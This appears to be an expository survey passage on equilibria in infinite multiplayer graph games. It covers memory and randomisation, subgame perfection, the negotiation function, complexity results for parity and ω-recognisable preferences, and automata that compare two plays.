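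If everyone instead chooses a direction at random each time, a, c and e win from every vertex. Player b cannot keep the token near her, because a or c will eventually pass it the other way. One bit of memory per player is also enough. If each player alternates between her two neighbours, the token still visits all six vertices infinitely often, and b, d and f cannot prevent this. Coin tosses can thus replace memory needed only to spread the token over a component. Similarly, in two-player Muller games, a player who can toss coins needs no memory if every superset of a winning set is also winning for her, a result Horn credits to Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger.

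### A game where coin tosses make things worse

In a 1-3 Muller objective, it is the losing sets that each have only losing subsets or only losing supersets. Alluwaym and colleagues show that two players with such goals may have no memoryless equilibrium, even with randomisation. In their game, player 1 repeatedly chooses a or b, and player 2 answers each time with c or d. The winner depends on which of these four vertices recur:

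| Recurring choices | Winner |
|---|---|
| a and c, or b and d | player 1 |
| a and d, or b and c | player 2 |
| three of the four | the player who sticks to one choice |
| all four | nobody |

If neither player randomises, the loser can win by changing her choice. If only one player randomises, she loses, but could win by settling on the right choice. If both randomise, all four vertices recur and both lose, but either could win by settling on one choice.

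One bit of memory is enough for an equilibrium. Player 2 always chooses c. Player 1 starts with a, then chooses a after c and b after d, and wins. If player 2 eventually settles on d, player 1 settles on b and still wins. If player 2 keeps switching between c and d, all four vertices recur and player 2 still loses. Random moves cannot replace this memory because they make too many vertices recur.

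These goals are not parity goals, since {a, c} and {b, d} both win for player 1 but their union does not. The example therefore does not show whether parity goals with priorities 1, 2 and 3 can also require memory.

### Sinks and a single value for endless play

Alluwaym and colleagues prove that games with any number of reachability and safety players have subgame-perfect equilibria in pure memoryless strategies if all the reachability players' targets and all the vertices the safety players must avoid are sinks. Kehagias had already shown that these games have Nash equilibria in such strategies, but his proof relied on a fixed-point theorem and gave no way to construct them.

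With more than two levels of success, this is no longer true. Boros, Gurvich and several co-authors have long studied games in which each sink is a separate outcome and all infinite plays that avoid the sinks count as one further outcome. The four-vertex game is one of these. With two players, such games always have an equilibrium in pure memoryless strategies from a given starting vertex. Dividing the outcomes into wins and losses makes endless play a win for one player, while the other must reach certain sinks to win. Whichever player can win has a memoryless winning strategy. The two-player shortcut described earlier combines one winning strategy for each player without punishment, so the equilibrium is memoryless too.

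With three players, there may be no such equilibrium. The smallest known counterexample comes from Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2016), in *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria*, who found it with a computer search. It has seven vertices and contains the four-vertex game, with the same preferences. A new player 3 starts at vertex 0 and moves the token to vertex 2 or to a new vertex 5. From vertex 5, player 1 moves it to vertex 1 or to a new sink 6. The utilities below express the required preferences:

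| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sink 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sink 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| sink 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| alternating between 1 and 2 forever | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The four-vertex game has no memoryless profile that is an equilibrium from both vertex 1 and vertex 2. The additional vertices in the seven-vertex game exploit this by letting players choose the starting vertex. *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations* (2021) describes a simpler method, in which chance makes that choice.

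Suppose that some memoryless strategies, randomised or not, form an equilibrium from vertex 0. There are three cases:

- **Player 2 goes out from vertex 2 with positive probability.** Player 1 can then reach sink 4, her favourite, with certainty by always going in, so the equilibrium must also lead there with certainty. If she always goes in from vertex 1, player 2 would rather alternate forever. If she sometimes leaves, the token must never reach vertex 1, so player 3 always moves to vertex 2 and player 2 goes out immediately. Player 3 then gets 0, but moving to vertex 5 would give her a chance of reaching sink 3 or 6.
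- **Player 2 always goes in, and so does player 1 from vertex 1.** Player 3 prefers endless alternation to sink 6 and can obtain it by moving to vertex 2. The token must therefore alternate forever, but player 1 would rather leave for sink 3.
- **Player 2 always goes in, but player 1 sometimes leaves vertex 1.** Player 3 can make sure that the token ends in sink 3, which gives her 2, so it must end there. If it passes through vertex 5, player 1 would rather move to sink 6. If it goes directly to vertex 2, player 2 would rather go out.

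There is an equilibrium with memory in which player 3 moves to vertex 5 and player 1 moves to sink 6. If player 3 moves to vertex 2 instead, player 2 goes out to sink 4, which is the worst outcome for player 3. If player 1 moves to vertex 1, player 2 always goes in, so player 1 gets at most 1. Player 2 needs one bit to remember whether the token has visited vertex 5, since she has to make different moves at the same vertex depending on who deviated. Randomizing her moves cannot replace this bit, because a random choice does not depend on who deviated.

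Nash's theorem that finite games have equilibria in randomised strategies does not apply here, because it requires payoffs that change continuously with the probabilities. If players 1 and 2 both always go in, the token alternates forever with certainty, but if either leaves with a tiny probability at each visit, the token eventually leaves with certainty. Boros and colleagues also show that, for some utilities, there is no equilibrium in which the players choose their move at each vertex by a separate coin toss before the game and then keep to those moves.

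### When pure memoryless strategies are enough

In the counterexample, player 1 owns two non-sink vertices and the other players own one each. *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games* (Boros, Gurvich and Makino, 2025) proves that a pure memoryless equilibrium always exists if every player owns just one non-sink vertex. It also proves this for games with at most three sinks in which every player ranks endless play last.

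The argument is short when each player owns one vertex and everyone ranks endless play last. If a vertex has edges only to sinks, its owner's choice is obvious, so we can assume that every vertex has an edge that does not lead to a sink. The agreed play follows a shortest path to a sink, and the last player on the path chooses the sink she likes best among those she can reach directly. Players off the path avoid moving to sinks. Nobody earlier on the path can reach a sink in one move, because the path is a shortest one. After a deviation, the token therefore returns to the path or circulates forever, unless the last player deviated by moving to another sink, which she likes no better. The players don't need to remember who deviated because the same threat works against everyone.

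Nobody knows whether a pure memoryless equilibrium always exists when everyone ranks endless play last and there are more than three sinks. Boros and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that it does not, but Boros, Gurvich and Makino conjectured in 2025 that it does.

Another conjecture, "Catch 22", is that every game without a pure memoryless equilibrium has at least two players who each prefer endless play to at least two sinks. Players 2 and 3 in the seven-vertex game have this preference. *A counterexample to conjecture "Catch 22"* (Butyrin, Gurvich and colleagues, 2024) refutes the conjecture for games with several different cyclic outcomes, but it remains open when all endless plays count as the same outcome.

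## Equilibria that remain rational after a deviation

A Nash equilibrium may depend on an empty threat, one that a player would regret carrying out. Subgame perfection rules out such threats. Paul and Simon trace the concept to a 1965 article by Reinhard Selten.

A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it prescribes a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every history, including histories it would never produce. If payoffs are prefix-independent, two histories that end at the same vertex leave the same game, but the players may still behave differently after them.

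In the variant of the four-vertex game where player 1 gets 0 in {3} and 1 in {1, 2}, her threat to leave if the token comes back fails this condition after the history 1 2 1. But the variant has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players always go in. Player 2 gets her favourite outcome, and leaving would only lower player 1's payoff.

In a finite game, backward induction always finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It considers one decision at a time, which is enough because a player who cannot gain by changing any single move cannot gain by changing several. In an infinite game, however, a player can change infinitely many moves, and may gain by doing so even when no single change would help.

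### Why win/lose games always have one

Ummels proved in 2006 that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists whenever each player wins or loses according to an ω-regular goal. Alluwaym and colleagues add that finite-memory strategies are enough. It suffices to consider parity goals, because a product with suitable automata turns all the players' goals into parity goals at once. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021), in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games*, give a short version of the proof, which prunes the arena:

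1. For each player, find the vertices from which she can force a win along the edges that are left, and choose one memoryless strategy that wins from all of them.
2. At each of these vertices that she owns, keep the edge that her strategy uses and delete the others.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

If player i can force a win from a vertex, she now wins every play from there along the remaining edges, because her only remaining moves follow a winning strategy. If she cannot force a win from a vertex, the others can beat her from there with a memoryless strategy that uses only remaining edges. Against this strategy, the token never reaches a vertex where one of her edges was deleted, so the deleted edges cannot help her.

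In the equilibrium, all players plan to use only remaining edges, and they remember who last departed from the plan. The others then play against that player the strategy that beats her wherever she cannot force a win. Suppose that after some history the plan makes player i lose. From then on, the plan never passes through a vertex from which she could force a win. If she departs from it, she only reaches another vertex from which she cannot force a win, and the others beat her. Punishing her makes nobody give up a win they could have forced, because the punishing moves use only remaining edges.

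For example, suppose each player in the original four-vertex game wins if she gets utility 1 or more. Player 1 can force a win from vertex 1 only by going out, and player 2 can force one from vertex 2 only by going out to vertex 4. Pruning therefore leaves an equilibrium in which both always go out and only player 1 wins from vertex 1. It deletes a better equilibrium, in which player 1 always goes in, player 2 always goes out, and both win.

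The proof works because a player who can force a win can't do any better, so she loses nothing if we fix her move. With three utility levels, this is no longer true. Player 1 can secure a utility of 1 by leaving vertex 1, but if we fixed that move, she would lose her chance of getting 2.

### The four-vertex game has none

Paul and Simon use the four-vertex game to show that some rankings allow no subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they leave the proof to the reader. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) credits the example to a 2003 article by Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille.

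Suppose the game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

1. After every history, the token would end up in a sink. Otherwise player 1 would get 0 from endless alternation, and she could leave at her next visit to vertex 1 and get 1.
2. After every history that ends at vertex 2, the token would end up in sink 4. If it ended up in sink 3, player 2 would get 0, and she could get 1 by going out.
3. Player 1 would therefore always go in, since this leads to sink 4 and gives her 2, while leaving gives her 1.
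4. But if player 1 always goes in, player 2 can also go in forever and get 2 instead of 1. This contradicts the assumption that the strategies are an equilibrium after every history.

Two players with three levels each are thus enough to break existence. All three levels matter for both players. If either player stopped distinguishing between two neighbouring levels, the game would have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in memoryless strategies:

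| Change to the rankings | Player 1 always goes | Player 2 always goes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is indifferent between {1, 2} and {3} | in | in |
| Player 1 is indifferent between {3} and {4} | out | out |
| Player 2 is indifferent between {3} and {4} | out | in |
| Player 2 is indifferent between {4} and {1, 2} | in | out |

The original game still has no subgame-perfect equilibrium if players may toss coins. If they maximise expected utility, the same four steps hold with probability one. Endless alternation must have probability zero, because otherwise it would become almost certain after some history, and player 1 would then leave. Player 2 can secure a payoff of 1 at vertex 2, so the token must go from there to sink 4 with probability one. Player 1 then always goes in, and player 2 again gains by going in forever.

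Coin tosses do yield an approximate equilibrium, in which player 2 always goes out and player 1 leaves with a small probability δ at each visit to vertex 1. If player 2 tries to alternate forever, the token reaches sink 3 with probability 1 and she gets 0. Player 1 expects 2 − δ from vertex 1 and could get at most 2. No player can therefore gain more than δ by deviating after any history. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, observes that known examples need only this mild randomisation, in which an unlikely move deters infinitely repeated deviations. It is an open question whether such approximate equilibria exist in every mean-payoff game.

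### Paul and Simon's test

Paul and Simon look for subgame-perfect equilibria in the LAR tree, the finite tree on which they carry out backward induction. They state that for win/lose goals, the strategies from the tree are always subgame-perfect, but ties can make this false. Take the four-vertex game in which each player wins if she gets at least 1, with the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 4. At the record 34#12, player 2 wins in the tree whether she goes in or out, and the tie-breaking rule selects "in". At 34#21, player 1 leaves, because staying counts in the tree as endless alternation, which she loses. After the history 1 2 1 2, these strategies send the token back to vertex 1 and then to sink 3, so player 2 loses, although she could have won by going out. This counterexample does not come from a published source. It does not affect the existence of an equilibrium, since Ummels's proof does not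 use the tree.

For general rankings, Paul and Simon test whether the choices in the tree depend on where the tree begins. For every record, they build a new tree with that record at the root and check whether backward induction could produce the original tree's choice for that record at the new root. According to their theorem, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists exactly when backward induction on the original tree can produce a set of choices that all pass this check. If there are ties, backward induction can produce several sets of choices, and the test has to try them all.

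The four-vertex game has no ties, so there is only one set of choices to check:

| Record | Choice in the original tree | Choice at the root of a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 234#1 | in | in |
| #3412 | out | out |
| 34#21 | out | out |
| 34#12 | in | out |

At 34#12, player 2's move in closes a loop in the original tree but not in the new one. In the new tree, player 1 moves next and would leave, so player 2 goes out. Player 2's choices in the two trees therefore differ, and the test correctly reports that no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

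The test is far too slow to use. For an arena with m vertices, Paul and Simon bound its running time by

m^(2 · m!) · m^((m!)²),

up to a constant factor. For four vertices, this is about 5 · 10³⁷⁵, and the bound rests on the same underestimate of the tree's size as their bound for Nash equilibria. The proof also shares the gap in their argument for Nash equilibria, because it assumes that each record has a single choice. The printed pseudocode adds a further error by answering "yes" at the first disagreement, which contradicts the theorem.

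### The negotiation function

A different approach starts from the guaranteed values, which are calculated as if the coalition against a player would do anything to hold her down. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the coalition's members punish her only in ways that they can accept themselves, so she may be able to demand more. If she can, she will accept fewer ways of punishing the other players, who may then be able to demand more in turn. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) formalizes this reasoning as the negotiation function.

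The function takes as input a requirement λ, which assigns to each vertex v the lowest utility λ(v) that the owner of v will accept in a play through v. A play is consistent with λ if, for every vertex v it visits, the owner of v gets at least λ(v).

Now suppose that player i owns v and the others form a coalition against her. Their joint strategy is λ-rational if, after every history that can arise under it, player i could still make moves that lead to a continuation consistent with λ. The coalition can thus defend each of its moves by assuming that player i will cooperate from now on. The new requirement nego(λ)(v) is the highest utility that player i can get against the λ-rational strategy that is worst for her:

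nego(λ)(v) = min over λ-rational τ of max over s of uᵢ(Inf(ρ)),

where τ is the coalition's strategy, s is player i's strategy and ρ is the play from v that they produce. If there is no λ-rational strategy, the value is ∞.

The computation begins with λ₀, which imposes no requirements. The coalition can then use any strategy, so λ₁(v) is the value the owner of v can guarantee, and the plays consistent with λ₁ are the outcomes of Nash equilibria. Applying the function again gives λ₂, λ₃ and so on. Requirements never fall, and if the players have at most r utility levels, each requirement can rise at most r times, counting the step to ∞. The process therefore stops after at most r · |V| changes. The result is the least fixed point λ*, and a play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with λ*.

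One direction of this theorem has a short proof. Given a subgame-perfect equilibrium, let λ(v) be the lowest utility that the owner of v gets from the equilibrium's continuation after any history ending at v. All these continuations are consistent with λ, so the other players' strategies are λ-rational. After a history whose continuation gives the owner exactly λ(v), she cannot gain by deviating, so nego(λ)(v) is at most λ(v). Since nego never lowers a requirement, λ is a fixed point, and λ* is at most λ. The outcome is therefore consistent with λ*. For the converse, one builds strategies in which the players respond to each deviation with a λ*-rational punishment.

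In the variant where leaving is player 1's worst outcome, both players start with a guaranteed value of 1 at their own vertices. Player 1 can no longer credibly threaten to leave, because leaving would give her 0. Player 2 can then send the token back every time and get 2, so her requirement rises to 2. The requirements (1, 2) at vertices 1 and 2 are a fixed point, and only endless alternation meets them. The payoffs (2, 1) are no longer possible, because they depended on player 1's threat.

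In the original four-vertex game, the requirements keep rising:

| Requirements | At vertex 1 | At vertex 2 | Plays from vertex 1 that meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₀ | 0 | 0 | all |
| λ₁ | 1 | 1 | player 1 leaves at once, or player 2 leaves at some visit |
| λ₂ | 2 | 1 | player 2 leaves at some visit |
| λ₃ | 2 | 2 | none |
| λ₄ | ∞ | ∞ | none |

Player 1's requirement rises from λ₁ to λ₂ because player 2 now insists on a utility of at least 1 whenever the token reaches vertex 2. Player 2 must therefore be willing to leave eventually if player 1 keeps going in, and her leaving gives player 1 a utility of 2. Player 2's requirement stays at 1 because player 1 may still punish her by leaving, which gives player 1 her required utility of 1.

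This punishment disappears from λ₂ to λ₃. Player 1 now requires 2, so she can never leave, and player 2 can alternate forever and get 2. But no play gives both players 2, so no λ₃-rational strategy exists, the requirements become infinite, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The complexity for parity goals

Games with parity goals always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not always one with the required winners and losers. Grädel and Ummels showed that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-hard and can be done in exponential time with an algorithm based on tree automata. Brice and colleagues later proved that the problem is NP-complete.

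A game between two new players, Prover and Challenger, tests whether the coalition can keep player i from winning. Prover proposes a play consistent with λ. Challenger either accepts it or makes player i deviate from it at one of her vertices, and Prover then proposes a new play from the vertex she moves to. Challenger wins if player i wins the resulting play, which may contain infinitely many deviations.

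If Prover can win, she can do so by proposing the same play each time she starts from a given vertex. In a graph with n vertices, each of these plays can be a lasso with at most n³ + n² vertices before the cycle and n² on it. One lasso per vertex is therefore a short proof that the coalition succeeds. To check it, one builds a graph with a node for each lasso and an edge for each possible deviation. Prover's strategy fails if player i can reach a lasso that player i wins, or can win by deviating infinitely often.

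The short proof for the constrained problem contains a requirement λ, the lassos that show it is a fixed point, and a play that is consistent with λ and has the right winners. λ need not be the least fixed point, because a play consistent with any fixed point is also consistent with the least one. NP-hardness follows from a game much like the one Ummels built from a Boolean formula, but with a player for each literal instead of each variable. All players in this game have co-Büchi goals, so the problem is NP-complete for co-Büchi goals too.

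If the numbers of players and priorities are both fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on these numbers. Deciding whether an equilibrium outcome satisfies a given formula of linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete.

Mean-payoff games are harder to handle because the requirements can keep rising forever without reaching a fixed point. Still, Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, reports that the constrained problem is NP-complete for them too. One can analyse the negotiation function directly instead of iterating it.

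### Arbitrary preferences over finitely many payoffs

In September 2026, Bruyère and colleagues determined the complexity for games with ω-recognisable preferences, which include all games where players rank recurring sets. In these games, each player has finitely many payoffs, and for each payoff, the plays that yield it form an ω-regular set, which the input describes by a deterministic parity automaton. A player's preference between payoffs can be any relation, even a cyclic one.

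The constrained problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only conjectured for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems. The result holds even for two players, and separately for games with only three payoffs per player.

Their algorithm also uses a contest between Prover and Challenger, but here Prover proposes one move at a time. At the start, she announces a payoff for every player. Challenger accepts each move or makes the owner of the vertex choose another. After a deviation, Prover announces new payoffs, and the deviator must not prefer her new payoff to any that Prover announced for her during her current series of deviations. Prover wins in three cases:

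- The deviations stop, and the play yields the payoffs she announced last.
- At least two players deviate infinitely often. An equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.
- One player deviates infinitely often, but does not prefer the resulting payoff to any of those on record for her.

Challenger wins this contest in the four-vertex game. Suppose Prover announces (2, 1) and plans to have player 2 leave. Challenger makes player 2 send the token back. If Prover keeps announcing (2, 1), Challenger does this forever, and player 2 gets 2, which she prefers to 1. If Prover instead announces (1, 0) and proposes that player 1 leave, Challenger moves the token to vertex 2 on player 1's behalf. Prover may now announce at most 1 for player 1, which leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 2). In either case, Challenger makes the player whose announced payoff is 0 leave and get 1 instead.

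Not counting the states of the automata, this contest has at most 2,592 positions, compared with about 10³⁷⁵ steps in Paul and Simon's bound. In general, the running time is polynomial if the numbers of players, payoffs and priorities are fixed. One can therefore decide in polynomial time whether a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists when the number of players is fixed, each player's payoff is their highest recurring priority, and there are only a few priorities.

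To prove hardness, Bruyère and colleagues build a game in which two players, Eve and Adam, simulate a Turing machine, taking turns to choose its moves. Eve writes out the contents of the tape after each step, and either player can stop the game by accusing the other of cheating. A false accusation is as bad for the accuser as overlooking a real mistake, so both play honestly in equilibrium. The payoffs depend on whether someone cheated earlier in the play, not only on which vertices recur, so the proof does not show that the problem is equally hard when players rank recurring sets and those rankings have a short description.

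The table compares the constrained problems for the two kinds of equilibrium. The entry for reachability and safety goals comes from Alluwaym and colleagues.

| Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| reachability or safety goals | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| co-Büchi or parity goals | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| ω-recognisable preferences | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
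| ω-recognisable preferences, fixed number of payoffs per player | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

### Weak subgame perfection

One way to restore existence is to allow only finite deviations, in which a player departs from her strategy after finitely many histories. A profile is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player can gain by a finite deviation. It is enough to check deviations that change a single move. Brice cites a 2021 proof by Bruyère, Le Roux, Pauly and Raskin that every prefix-independent game has a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. The result therefore applies however the players rank the sets of recurring states.

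In the four-vertex game, player 1 can always go in and player 2 can always go out. If player 2 sends the token back a few times, she still gets 1 when she leaves. She would gain only by sending it back forever, which is not a finite deviation.

Brice computes the outcomes of such equilibria with a simpler version of the negotiation function. The owner of v chooses the successor w that maximizes the lowest utility she can get from a play that starts at w and is consistent with λ, and this maximum is the new requirement at v. For the four-vertex game, the requirements again go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), but then stop changing. Whether player 2 leaves or sends the token back, every consistent continuation now ends in sink 4, so her requirement stays at 1. All weak subgame-perfect equilibria from vertex 1 therefore have the payoffs (2, 1).

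None of them is a Nash equilibrium. After every history ending at vertex 1, the continuation must lead to sink 4, so player 1 always goes in. Player 2 could therefore get 2 by alternating forever. Weak subgame perfection thus rules out player 1's empty threats but still lets player 2 gain by deviating forever. It makes sense only if something outside the game prevents such endless deviations.

Payoffs are continuous when what happens very late in a play makes almost no difference to them. For such payoffs, it is enough to check finite deviations, so weak and ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria are the same, as Brice and colleagues note. Payoffs that depend on the recurring set are usually not continuous, since no finite part of a play determines which vertices recur. The constrained problem is no easier under the weaker condition and remains NP-complete for both parity and mean-payoff games.

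## Preferences defined by automata that compare two plays

A utility on recurring sets assigns each play a value. A player may instead compare plays directly, for instance by which one reaches a target later. In Bruyère and Raskin's model, each player i has a finite automaton that reads two plays x and y side by side and accepts if she prefers y to x, written x ≺ᵢ y.

At each step, the automaton reads one vertex from each of the plays x and y and moves to its next state. It is a deterministic parity automaton, so each state has a priority, and it accepts the pair if the highest recurring priority is even. A relation is ω-automatic if such an automaton accepts it. The definition does not require the preference to be transitive.

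### Building the automaton

A player with a Büchi target T prefers y to x if T recurs in y but not in x. Her automaton needs three states, and the last pair of vertices determines which one it is in:

| Last pair of vertices | Priority of the state |
|---|---|
| the vertex of x is in T | 3 |
| only the vertex of y is in T | 2 |
| neither vertex is in T | 1 |

If x visits T infinitely often, the highest recurring priority is 3 and the automaton rejects. If only y does, the highest is 2 and it accepts. If neither does, the highest is 1 and it rejects.

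The same idea works for a player whose payoff is her highest recurring priority. When x is at a vertex of priority p and y is at one of priority q, the automaton enters a state of priority max(2p + 1, 2q). The automaton's highest recurring priority is then even exactly when y has the higher payoff. This gives five states for each player in the four-vertex game. On the plays 1 3 3 3… and 1 2 4 4…, player 1's automaton eventually reads only the pair (3, 4), which has priority max(3, 4) = 4. Since 4 is even, the automaton accepts, which matches her preference for {4} over {3}.

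Now suppose that a player wants to reach T as late as possible, but likes never reaching it least. As with arriving early, no automaton that reads one play can compute this payoff, but an automaton that reads two plays only has to notice which one arrives first:

- If x arrives first, it accepts once y arrives too.
- If y arrives first, it accepts as long as x never arrives.
- If both arrive at the same step, or neither ever does, it rejects.

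### When a preference sorts plays into finitely many classes

A relation is ω-recognisable if it is a finite union of products,

(X₁ × Y₁) ∪ … ∪ (Xₘ × Yₘ),

where every Xₖ and Yₖ is an ω-regular set of plays. Separate automata can then read x and y, and one only has to combine their results. The Büchi preference is a single product, in which X contains the plays where T does not recur and Y those where it does.

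Every ω-recognisable relation is ω-automatic, but the preference for arriving late shows that the converse is false. Suppose this preference were a union of m products Xₖ × Yₖ. There are infinitely many possible arrival steps but only finitely many combinations of the sets Xₖ and Yₖ, so some two plays x and y that reach T at different steps would belong to exactly the same sets. Let y be the later one. Then x ≺ y, so some product contains (x, y). Since y belongs to the same sets as x, that product also contains (y, y), which would mean that the player prefers y to itself, a contradiction.

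The positive result assumes that the automaton accepts a preorder ≲, where x ≲ y means that play y is at least as good as play x. The player strictly prefers y if x ≲ y but not y ≲ x. Two plays are equivalent if each is at least as good as the other. Bruyère and Raskin show that an ω-automatic preorder is ω-recognisable exactly when it has finitely many equivalence classes.

If the preorder is a union of m products Xₖ × Yₖ, there are at most 4ᵐ possibilities for which of the sets Xₖ and Yₖ a play belongs to. Two plays that belong to the same sets compare the same way with every play, including each other, so they are equivalent.

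Conversely, suppose there are finitely many classes. The plays equivalent to a given lasso form an ω-regular set, because an automaton can generate the lasso while it reads the other play. If the classes of the lassos found so far do not cover all plays, the remaining plays form a non-empty ω-regular set. Every such set contains a lasso, which belongs to a new class. After finitely many steps the classes cover all plays, so each class is ω-regular and the preorder is a union of products of classes.

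Taking the product of the arena with automata for these classes turns the preference into a ranking of recurring sets. If some classes are incomparable, one first numbers them consistently with the strict preferences, as for acyclic preferences. A game in which every player has an ω-recognisable preorder is therefore a generalised Muller game on a larger arena, and has an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies.

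### A one-player game with no equilibrium

With infinitely many classes, an equilibrium may not exist. In Bruyère and Raskin's example, a single player starts at vertex a, where she can stay or move to a sink b. She wants to reach b as late as possible, but never reaching it is her worst outcome. Whatever she does, she could have done better, as in Le Roux and Pauly's example of a player who can stay or leave, but here a small automaton describes the preference.

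The cause is an infinite chain of plays in which the player prefers each play to the one before. A preorder with finitely many equivalence classes has no such chain.

Having finitely many classes does not guarantee an equilibrium if the relation is not a preorder. As in the earlier example with three sinks, a player with cyclic preferences may have a profitable deviation from every choice, and Bruyère and colleagues show that this can happen with only two sinks. An equilibrium is also impossible if a player's automaton accepts every pair (x, x), because keeping her strategy would then count as a profitable deviation. The automaton should therefore describe strict preference, or one should first derive the strict preference from a preorder.

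These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Le Roux's 2013 theorem also covers a player who wants to reach a target as early as possible, although her preference has infinitely many classes.

One can test efficiently whether an automaton's relation has the required properties. To test transitivity, one runs three copies of the automaton on plays x, y and z and looks for a case where x ≺ y and y ≺ z but not x ≺ z. This problem is NL-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time, and in logarithmic memory if the algorithm may guess. The same bound holds for reflexivity, totality, prefix independence and, for relations given by a deterministic parity automaton, recognisability.

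### Checking a given profile

Suppose that the input describes each player's strategy by a finite machine. To decide whether the profile is an equilibrium, one builds an automaton for each player i that accepts a pair (x, y) if it meets three conditions:

1. The play x is the outcome of the profile.
2. The play y can result when player i deviates and the others keep their machines.
3. Player i prefers y to x.

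The profile is an equilibrium exactly when none of these automata accepts anything. In the equilibrium with payoffs (2, 1) of the four-vertex game described earlier, x is 1 2 4 4 4…. Player 2 can produce only one other play, 1 2 1 3 3 3…, and player 1 can produce only 1 3 3 3… besides x. Each player prefers x to her own alternative.

The automata have to track the memory of all the machines at once. If ten players have machines with ten memory states each, there are ten billion combinations. But an algorithm can generate them one at a time, so the check needs only polynomial space. With a fixed number of players, the automata have polynomial size and the check takes polynomial time.

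In general the problem is PSPACE-complete. For the lower bound, Bruyère and Raskin turn a Turing machine with n tape cells into a game with n + 1 players. The strategies of the first n players simulate the machine. Player k stores the symbol in cell k as the memory state of her strategy and moves the token whenever the tape head is on that cell. The last player decides at the start whether to let the simulation run or move to a sink. Her strategy chooses the sink, but she would prefer a play in which the machine accepts. The profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the machine does not accept.

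It is easier to decide whether a given lasso π is the outcome of some equilibrium. For each player i, her automaton compares π with the actual play. This gives a parity game in which the coalition wins if player i does not prefer the actual play to π. The lasso is an equilibrium outcome if no player prefers π to itself and each coalition wins from every position on π where its opponent moves. The problem has therefore had a polynomial-time algorithm since November 2026. Bruyère and Raskin also show that it is at least as hard as solving parity games.

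### Deciding existence with two Provers

Testing every lasso in turn would never end if no equilibrium existed. Bruyère and Raskin instead reduce the existence problem to a game between two Provers and a Challenger:

1. The first Prover builds a play ρ, the proposed outcome, one edge at a time.
2. Challenger accepts each edge or makes the owner of the vertex, player i, take a different one.
3. After a deviation, Challenger moves for player i and the second Prover moves for the coalition. Together they produce a second play ρ′, while the first Prover continues ρ.
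4. The Provers win if Challenger never deviates, or if player i does not prefer ρ′ to ρ.

The first Prover must not see whether Challenger has deviated. Otherwise she could win in the two-vertex game, even though it has no equilibrium. She would keep ρ at vertex a until Challenger moved to b in ρ′, and then move to b one step later, which would make ρ the better play. If she can't see the deviation, she has to choose ρ without knowing about it, and Challenger can always do better by moving to b later than ρ does, or by moving to b at all if ρ stays at a forever.

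With finitely many payoffs, a single Prover is enough, because she can announce the payoffs of ρ at the start. Bruyère and colleagues use this simpler game for ω-recognisable preferences. A finite game cannot include such an announcement when there are infinitely many classes.

An equilibrium exists exactly when the first Prover has a strategy such that, for every strategy of Challenger, the second Prover has a winning reply. To decide this, the algorithm merges the two Provers into one, whose moves include a table giving a reply for each position of the second Prover. It then replaces positions with sets of positions that the merged Prover cannot tell apart. Each step makes the game exponentially larger, and the result is an ordinary parity game.

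Let |Aᵢ| be the number of states in player i's automaton and dᵢ its highest priority. With n players, the three-player game has on the order of |V|⁴ · n² · |A₁| · … · |Aₙ| positions. For the four-vertex game with two five-state automata, this expression equals 25,600, and the last step may require checking 2 to the power 25,600 sets. The running time is exponential in |V|, in the product of the |Aᵢ| and in the sum of the dᵢ. Since the product grows exponentially with the number of players, the running time is doubly exponential in that number.

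The reduction also shows that if an equilibrium exists, one in finite-memory strategies does too.

### Values that are sets of plays

The method that Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, published in February avoids most of this growth. It begins with a new definition of what a player can guarantee. When plays have no numerical payoffs, there may be no highest threshold, so the value of a vertex v is the set of all plays that player 1 can guarantee to match or improve on:

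Val₁(v) = {π : player 1 has a strategy from v such that π ≲ ρ for every resulting play ρ}.

In the four-vertex game, player 1 can guarantee utility 1 from vertex 1, so Val₁(1) contains every play from there except those that end in sink 4. In the two-vertex game, Val₁(a) contains every play from a, because for each play player 1 can choose to leave later. No single strategy matches all these plays, so she has no optimal strategy.

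A set can also describe a choice between incomparable outcomes. Suppose player 1 can reach either of two targets, but not both, and cannot compare them. The value then contains plays that reach the first target and plays that reach the second, although no strategy matches both kinds.

An alternating automaton recognises this set. In some states such an automaton chooses one of several next states, and in others it splits into copies that must all accept. This one constructs ρ while reading π. Its state consists of the current vertex of π, the current vertex of ρ and the state of the automaton that compares them. The alternating automaton chooses a successor when player 1 is to move in ρ, and creates a copy for each successor when her opponent is to move. It accepts π exactly when player 1 has a strategy that makes every resulting ρ at least as good as π, and it has only 1 + |V|² · |A| states.

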